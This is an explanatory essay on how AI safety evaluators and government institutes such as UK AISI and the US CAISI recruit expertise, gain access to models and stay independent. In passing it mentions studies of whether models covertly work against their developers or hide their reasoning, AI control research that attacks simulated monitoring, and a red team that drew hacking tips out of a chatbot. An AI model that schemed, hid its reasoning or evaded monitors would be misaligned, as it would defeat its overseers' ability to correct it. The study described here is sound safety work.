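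By late November, both companies had agreements in place. The table's Anthropic entries come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Its OpenAI entries come from the terms quoted in the newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by thezvi, who welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | A limit on what they can see or say |
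|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Restrictions on publishing what employees tell them |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
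| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of the company's own alignment tests | No public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Anthropic's less established partners have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to do so.

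Being on site could help an evaluator, as it helped the scientists who visited a working TEA laser. She might notice that staff routinely dismiss one kind of warning, even though no document mentions it. But much of the benefit comes from unplanned conversations.

OpenAI's terms restrict such conversations more. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships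 over time.

Employees may also be nervous about talking to outside assessors. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, a cautious employee might well answer an assessor's questions and volunteer nothing else.

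At Anthropic the access is wider, but the knowledge may not spread far beyond the six people who have it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Simon's advice to ask whose head the knowledge is in applies here. The six will learn how a frontier lab assesses its risks, but METR as an organisation will learn only what they can pass on without breaking their agreements.

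The labs feared that evaluators would learn proprietary information and take it to rivals, according to Reuters. One measure under discussion would stop anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. That might protect trade secrets, but it would also stop an evaluator from comparing how two labs handle the same problem, which would be one of the best reasons to have evaluators. The judgement that the six people develop is harder to restrict, because they will keep it when they move to other work.

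Money can make an evaluator less independent. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objected in an open letter to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the labs they assess. The newsletter cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A lab that bought its evaluator would get a team with experience of its systems, but the public would lose an outside check.

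By November 2026, embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, according to Amodei, and OpenAI had only just signed its agreements. It is too early to tell how much the evaluators will learn, or whether either company will change a release because of them. Unlike most recruits, an embedded evaluator who is free to publish can put pressure on a company without having any standing inside it.

### Does recruiting only move scarce experts around?

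OpenAI hired Scandinaro away from Anthropic. If every new safety team recruits from an older one, the number of teams may grow without adding anyone who knows how to test a model. This objection is serious because so few people seem to have that skill. Tom's Guide repeats a figure from the film *The AI Doc* that fewer than 200 people work specifically on AI safety, compared with more than 20,000 on artificial general intelligence. The figure is weak evidence, since it is a round number from a film and depends heavily on who counts as working on safety. But CNBC also describes the independent evaluators as a handful of small groups.

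Moving an expert can still be useful if she makes more difference in her new job. Suppose a team's output equals the square root of its number of experts, so that each extra expert adds less than the one before. A lab with 100 experts then produces 10 units and an evaluator with four produces 2, for a total of 12. If one expert moves from the lab to the evaluator, the total rises to about 12.2.

- **One expert moves from the lab to the evaluator:** √99 + √5 = 12.19
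- **One expert moves from the evaluator to the lab:** √101 + √3 = 11.78

The formula is invented, and it ignores the cost of moving and any difference in what the two organisations do. But it suggests that the objection is stronger when a large lab recruits from a small evaluator than when a new evaluator recruits from a large lab. In the first case, the lab gains little from one more expert, while the evaluator loses a quarter of its staff.

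Recruits can add to the field's expertise if they teach. If an expert moves to a team of beginners and three of them can run her tests two years later, the field has more capable testers than before, even though her old employer lost one. How often this happens in AI safety is unknown, but Singh and Agrawal's results for inventors suggest that a new team shouldn't assume the teaching will happen on its own.

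Competition for experts may also spread good practices between companies, even when no knowledge passes between them. Amodei writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious motive for telling this story, and he gives no examples. But if he is right, scarcity gives experts some of the influence over companies that a lone recruit lacks, at least until they accept an offer.

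The most direct way to deal with a shortage of AI safety experts is to recruit people who aren't experts yet. SecureBio brings knowledge of biological weapons, and METR has advertised for engineers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That money will add experts if it pays for training people from neighbouring fields, but spending it mostly on outbidding other safety teams will raise the salaries of existing experts.

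## Can a government institute recruit its way to competence?

A company can try to hire an AI safety expert by outbidding her current employer, but a government usually can't. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, faced this problem in June 2023, when he became chair of a new British taskforce on frontier AI. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023), he called persuading leading researchers to join the government the hardest challenge so far. "We can't compete on compensation," he wrote, "but we can compete on mission."

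The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in February 2025. It started with almost no experts and published recruitment figures along the way, so it is a good case for studying how much a government can gain by hiring. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, recruited some similar people but has fared very differently.

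### From one researcher to a hundred

When Hogarth arrived, the department that housed the taskforce had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the taskforce included researchers from DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research and two other AI safety groups, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023).

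Two of the best-known senior recruits came from frontier labs. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on governance, joined in October 2023 and was chief technology officer by May 2024. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced him as a research director in February 2024, together with Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist from Oxford. The third research director, Yarin Gal, also came from Oxford and kept his post there.

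Others didn't stay long. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who had helped set up the taskforce, went back to his other work after six months. Rumman Chowdhury joined from the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in October 2023, and by February she and the institute had agreed to find other ways of working together.

The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and over 30 in May. The AI Security Institute says it now has more than 100 technical staff, but a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished in May 2026 puts the total number of employees at roughly 100. On either figure, most of the staff must have arrived after May 2024. By then the institute already had a team, tools and some experience of testing, which should have made it easier for new and existing staff to learn from one another.

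Hogarth measured progress by adding up the researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June 2023 to 50 in September, 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. This is a reasonable measure of recruitment but a poor measure of competence. Irving, who had eight years in machine learning, would add eight to the total when he arrived and subtract at least eight when he left, however much his colleagues had learned from him. Eight people with a year's experience each would also add eight.

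The limits on pay probably affect which experts join. The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, offers salaries of £65,000 to £145,000. About half of the top figure is a "technical allowance" added to the base salary. Even with the allowance, £145,000 (about $195,000) is little more than a third of the top base salary that OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness.

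People who accept such a pay cut presumably care about the work, which is useful to select for. But those who can earn the most elsewhere give up the most by joining. If labs pay more for people who can train large models than for people who can test them, the institute will find the testers easier to recruit. This is a guess about the market, but it fits the institute's work, which is mostly on finished models.

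The institute also gives important jobs to people without long careers in industry. Xander Davies, who leads a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses), is 25 and joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team recently got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours of attempts. So some of this work doesn't require years at a frontier lab, though Davies may have learned a good deal from colleagues with that experience.

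### Who made the first tests possible?

By early February 2024, almost eight months after the taskforce began, the institute had started to test companies' models before their release. That was quick for an organisation that began with one researcher, since METR's founders took about a year to reach the same point. But METR was one of the taskforce's first partners, so the government didn't have to learn everything from scratch.

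Irving can't be the reason for this speed, since he didn't start work until April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalls asking, while deciding whether to join, what he would do there if evaluations were already covered. Somebody asked him what he thought, so he wrote a long list of other topics on the whiteboard.

Leung arrived early enough, but her speciality was governance and safety protocols, and it isn't clear how much she contributed to the first tests. The less famous recruits from DeepMind, Microsoft and the nonprofits may have done more, and so may outside partners. The institute had more than 20 partners by February 2024, and some of them helped build its tests. One early partner was the security company Trail of Bits, where Heidy Khlaaf led the work. While at OpenAI, she had run the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code. The government could therefore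 get some of a lab's experience through a contract, without hiring anyone.

A lack of access to models may have held the institute back more than any shortage of skill. Several large AI companies promised early access in June 2023. At the end of October, when the team claimed 150 years of experience, the taskforce was still working with them to secure it. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, and the institute began testing within about three months. The team may also have needed those months to prepare, so the dates don't show which was the main obstacle.

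Outsiders waited longer to see results from pre-release tests of a named model. The first such results that the AI Security Institute lists date from 19 November 2024, about 17 months after the taskforce began. They cover an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the British and American institutes tested together.

### Brought, built and granted

The table groups the institute's main abilities and resources by likely origin. In most cases the evidence is a date or someone's recollection, so the middle column is partly inference.

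| Ability or resource | Likely main origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical advice on international agreements | Recruits | Colleagues consulted Irving within days of his arrival |
| Research on safety cases | Recruits at first, then several teams | The first team started soon after Irving joined, and later split |
| Inspect, the testing software | Built by the institute | The institute released it in April 2024, the month Irving started |
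| Simulated networks for testing cyberattacks | Built by the institute | They followed simpler tests that it had been running since 2023 |
| Computing power | Granted by the government | Priority access to national supercomputers |
| Unreleased models | Granted by their developers | Voluntary commitments and agreements |

Safety cases, in the second row, are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave in 2026, Irving says he first spent about 80% of his advisory time on them. Later he spent about 80% advising across most of the institute's research teams. This looks like a good way to spread a recruit's knowledge, because other people led the teams and did the work. For example, Joseph Bloom leads the team that studies whether models hide their reasoning, and Irving advises it. It will be easier to judge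 whether the teams have learned enough to manage without him after he has left.

What recruits brought is hard to separate from what the institute built, because recruits helped build it. Someone who had used a lab's test harness might have known which features Inspect needed. The difference still matters when people leave, because the institute keeps Inspect, and colleagues who never met its designers can run it. Knowledge now also flows out of the institute, as companies, academics and other governments use its tools (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*).

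Some of the expertise the institute needed was not available at any lab. When it began research on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from models that work against their developers, no developer had defences against such models in place, so the institute's researchers had to simulate the defences and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems of this kind, and a recruit from either today might know a lot about them, but in 2024 there was nobody with that experience to hire.

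Recruits may also bring a narrow view of the job, as Simon noticed among the planners of the Marshall Plan. Irving recalls that when he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he cared about seemed to belong inside a lab. He now considers this a mistake, and attributes it, "uncharitably", to his "AI lab blinders". Some research does need a lab's scale or its access to the inner workings of the newest models, but he had come to see that research as the important part. This is one person's account, and he has some reason to favour independent research organisations because he is about to found one. But if he is right, a government institute staffed entirely from labs might neglect useful work without noticing.

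The institute's directors brought knowledge of government instead. The first, Oliver Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office. His successor, interim director Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, 2025). A researcher from a lab could hardly have taught the institute how to get a quick decision from a ministry. Irving thinks quick decisions have become easier to get, because people in government who see results tend to allow more freedom. If so, the institute has earned some of its standing through its own work.

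### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public because people might use it for hacking. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system to find hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to chain many steps together. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours.

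| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Completed the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the next best | 16 | None |

The institute interpreted these results carefully. Its ranges had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm, so the tests couldn't show whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. Mythos also failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. The institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because Mythos had got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems. The institute gave the number of attempts, so readers can work out how uncertain the success rate is. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%.

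This is good evidence that by April 2026 the institute could test one of the world's most capable models and interpret the result sensibly. The six days are weaker evidence of speed, because the institute may have had the model before the announcement. Most of the work behind the comparison was also already done, since the institute had built the ranges and tested earlier models on them.

The evaluation provides very little evidence of how much hiring contributed. Experienced recruits may have designed the ranges, or staff may have learned to build them by running simpler tests for three years. Code breakers from British intelligence might have done as well as anyone from a lab. None of them could have produced the result without access to the model. A fair test of hiring would need a second institute with the same access and money but no recruits from labs, and no such institute exists.

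The ranges soon became less useful. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of Mythos completed all of them. A test that every leading model passes can't show which one is more dangerous, and the institute had already planned harder ranges with active defences. So being able to keep building new tests matters more to the institute than having any particular test, including one a recruit remembers from her old employer.

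### The American institute

The US institute also began by hiring a leading expert. Axios reported that in April 2024 the Commerce Department made Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety, to design and run tests of the most advanced models. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI and had also sat on the British taskforce's advisory board, which suggests such experts were scarce. Axios added that staff alone would not be enough, because the agency that housed the institute was short of money.

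The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, became its director. The Washington Post reported that he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's unnamed sources said officials were worried about his past work at Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration.

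The Commerce Department gave a different account. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (Mitchell, 2026), an official said the department had decided to move in another direction. It chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Neither account suggests that anyone doubted his technical ability.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall was resigning after three months. MeriTalk reported that Arvind Raman, the head of the centre's parent agency, also became the centre's acting director.

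By November the centre had another name, CAISSI, and still no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will let politics influence the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

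The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the top base salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness, the whole budget would pay for 18 people and leave nothing for computers.

The American case makes it harder to credit UK AISI's success to good recruitment alone. Both governments hired senior people from OpenAI within about six months of each other, and in November 2024 their institutes published a joint test of a model. Two years later, UK AISI had produced a widely cited evaluation, while the American centre was publishing little. The backgrounds of the first senior recruits can't explain that difference, but money, stable leadership and political support might. Two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations. The comparison also covers only what the American centre publishes, and it may still be doing good work that only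 officials see.

New York's new centre for testing AI models will have plenty of people but less access to the models. In November 2026 the state announced that more than 80 scientists would contribute to the centre, with computing power from a $500 million partnership. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Even if it recruited a very good tester from OpenAI, she would have to wait for each new model to be released.

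### How long is inside knowledge useful?

Someone who leaves a frontier lab for the government knows how the lab trained its models, which risks its staff took seriously and whose objections could delay a release. All of this knowledge goes out of date. Irving, for example, had left DeepMind more than two years before Anthropic announced Mythos.

Growth in models' abilities is a rough guide to how much can change in two years. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Capabilities would grow eightfold in two years at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. A lab's habits and internal politics may change much more slowly than its models, so what a recruit knows about how the lab makes decisions could stay current for longer than what she knows about its models' abilities.

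Continued access to models can replace some of the knowledge that goes out of date. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and its job advertisement mentions access to several labs' reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A recruit usually knows the unreleased models of one or perhaps two labs, while the institute can compare models from rivals that wouldn't show them to each other. After a few years there, a tester might know things about the field that nobody inside a single lab knows.

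Access to models doesn't necessarily include information about how they were trained. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models, but the institute says that its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Perhaps companies explain their general approach but not the details. Either way, former employees probably have the most to add about training, and their knowledge of it is probably the hardest to keep up to date.

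Hiring from labs is another way to stay current, and it makes staff turnover a little less harmful than it seems. Suppose everyone at an institute comes straight from a lab and stays for two years, with arrivals spread evenly. At any time, the average employee left her lab a year ago and has worked with the institute's own tests for a year. If everyone stays for six years instead, both figures rise to three years. An institute that relies only on such recruits therefore can't have people who know the labs as they are now and also know its own methods well. It can get closer to having both kinds of knowledge by keeping some staff for a long time and bringing others in for short periods.

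UK AISI seems to be doing roughly this, though perhaps not by design. Some of its researchers describe their time there as a "tour of duty" for which they turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages. Short tours have a drawback even when everyone's knowledge is up to date. If recruits needed about two years to recover from the move, like the star analysts who went to a similar firm, a two-year tour would end just as their performance recovered. Irving's tour lasted about two years, but he is leaving for family reasons, not for a better-paid job at a lab, and he will continue to advise the institute. That should help if his colleagues later have questions they didn't think to ask before he left.

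A secondment is an official form of such a short stay, in which someone works for another organisation and then returns to their own. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, joined the British taskforce on secondment in 2023 to help design tests of AI's effects on society. The UK agreed on transfers of experts with the United States in April 2024, and techUK (2024) describes a similar plan with Canada, alongside funding for researchers to spend time in the other country. A secondee from another government's institute does not answer to a commercial employer, and the lending institute benefits from what she learns when she returns.

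There is little evidence that secondments work. A plan to exchange staff doesn't show that many people went, or that their hosts could do anything new afterwards. In September 2025, nearly 18 months after their first agreement, the British and American governments again committed to exchanging talent between their institutes. They may have wanted to expand an exchange that worked, or to revive one that had hardly started.

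### Can former lab staff judge their old employers?

A government that hires from the companies it has to test will face questions about its independence. A tester may own shares in her old employer, have friends there or hope to go back. Even an indirect connection can cause suspicion. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that some people saw a conflict of interest in the Biden White House because an adviser and the staff he had hired had ties to a nonprofit that had received money from a major investor in Anthropic.

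Financial interests are the easiest to deal with. Hogarth had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it seemed it might soon be worth $900 billion. Selling was therefore expensive, as he says himself, and few potential recruits will be willing to give up so much. The sale removed his financial reason to favour the company, but not any opinions or friendships he had formed as an investor.

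British rules also cover what happens when people leave. The taskforce's appointments were subject to its department's conflict-of-interest policy and to the government's business appointment rules, which can delay a former official's next job or attach conditions to it. These rules might stop a tester from taking a lab's secrets straight to its rival, but they can't stop her from hoping for a job at the lab whose model she is testing. If the rules were much stricter, the government might lose recruits who have already accepted a large pay cut and don't want to be unemployable for a year afterwards.

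Hiring such people may still be better than the alternatives. A government without its own experts has to accept what companies tell it or rely on outside evaluators who often came from the same labs. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, argued that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get AI oversight right. At that time, Hogarth's department had one researcher.

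People who choose to leave a lab may not be inclined to defend it, either. Irving says he was uneasy at the thought that safety work inside labs also speeds up AI progress. He is polite about his former employers, but he doesn't talk like someone sent to protect them.

UK AISI's record gives this defence some support. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including models from Google and OpenAI, where its senior staff used to work. This rules out the crudest favouritism, but it doesn't show that staff examined every company's models equally hard or described the results equally plainly. Outsiders can't check this, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

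The institute could check for bias with the same kind of calculation that Singh and Agrawal used for patents. Suppose testers who came from lab A find an average of six flaws in each of A's models and nine in each of the other labs' models. Their colleagues find eight in A's models and nine in the others'. The difference in differences is:

(6 − 9) − (8 − 9) = −2

The former employees would be finding two fewer flaws in A's models than expected from everyone's other results. The numbers are invented, and in practice a former employee might find more flaws because she knows A's models better, which could hide some leniency. The result would also be very uncertain with only a few testers from each lab, but it would still be better evidence than a list of people's former employers.

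An institute could avoid the problem by barring recruits from testing their former employers' models, but it would then lose the part of their knowledge that is hardest to replace. As a compromise, recruits could suggest where to look and someone else could decide how serious the findings are.

Burns's removal shows another way these doubts can do harm. If the Post's account is right, he lost the job because of the same experience that qualified him for it. Rejecting people for ties to one disfavoured company doesn't protect a government's independence, since the government would presumably have accepted someone equally close to a company it liked. It may also discourage good candidates from leaving well-paid jobs for posts they could lose within a week.

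Personal ties may matter less than an institute's dependence on companies for access. UK AISI has no regulatory power. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have all made agreements that include commitments to work with it, and the number of models it has tested suggests that such cooperation can work well. But a company unhappy with a report could be slower to provide its next model, and even a tester with no ties to the industry would have to consider that.

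American access is voluntary too. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. On 10 November two members of Congress introduced a bill to make reviews compulsory for the most powerful models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency each model before its release, along with information about its training and safety tests. They would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. The agency would have 30 days for each review, extendable by another 30, and the developer could release the model if the agency missed the deadline. So even with these powers, the agency would need enough people who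 can finish the tests in time.
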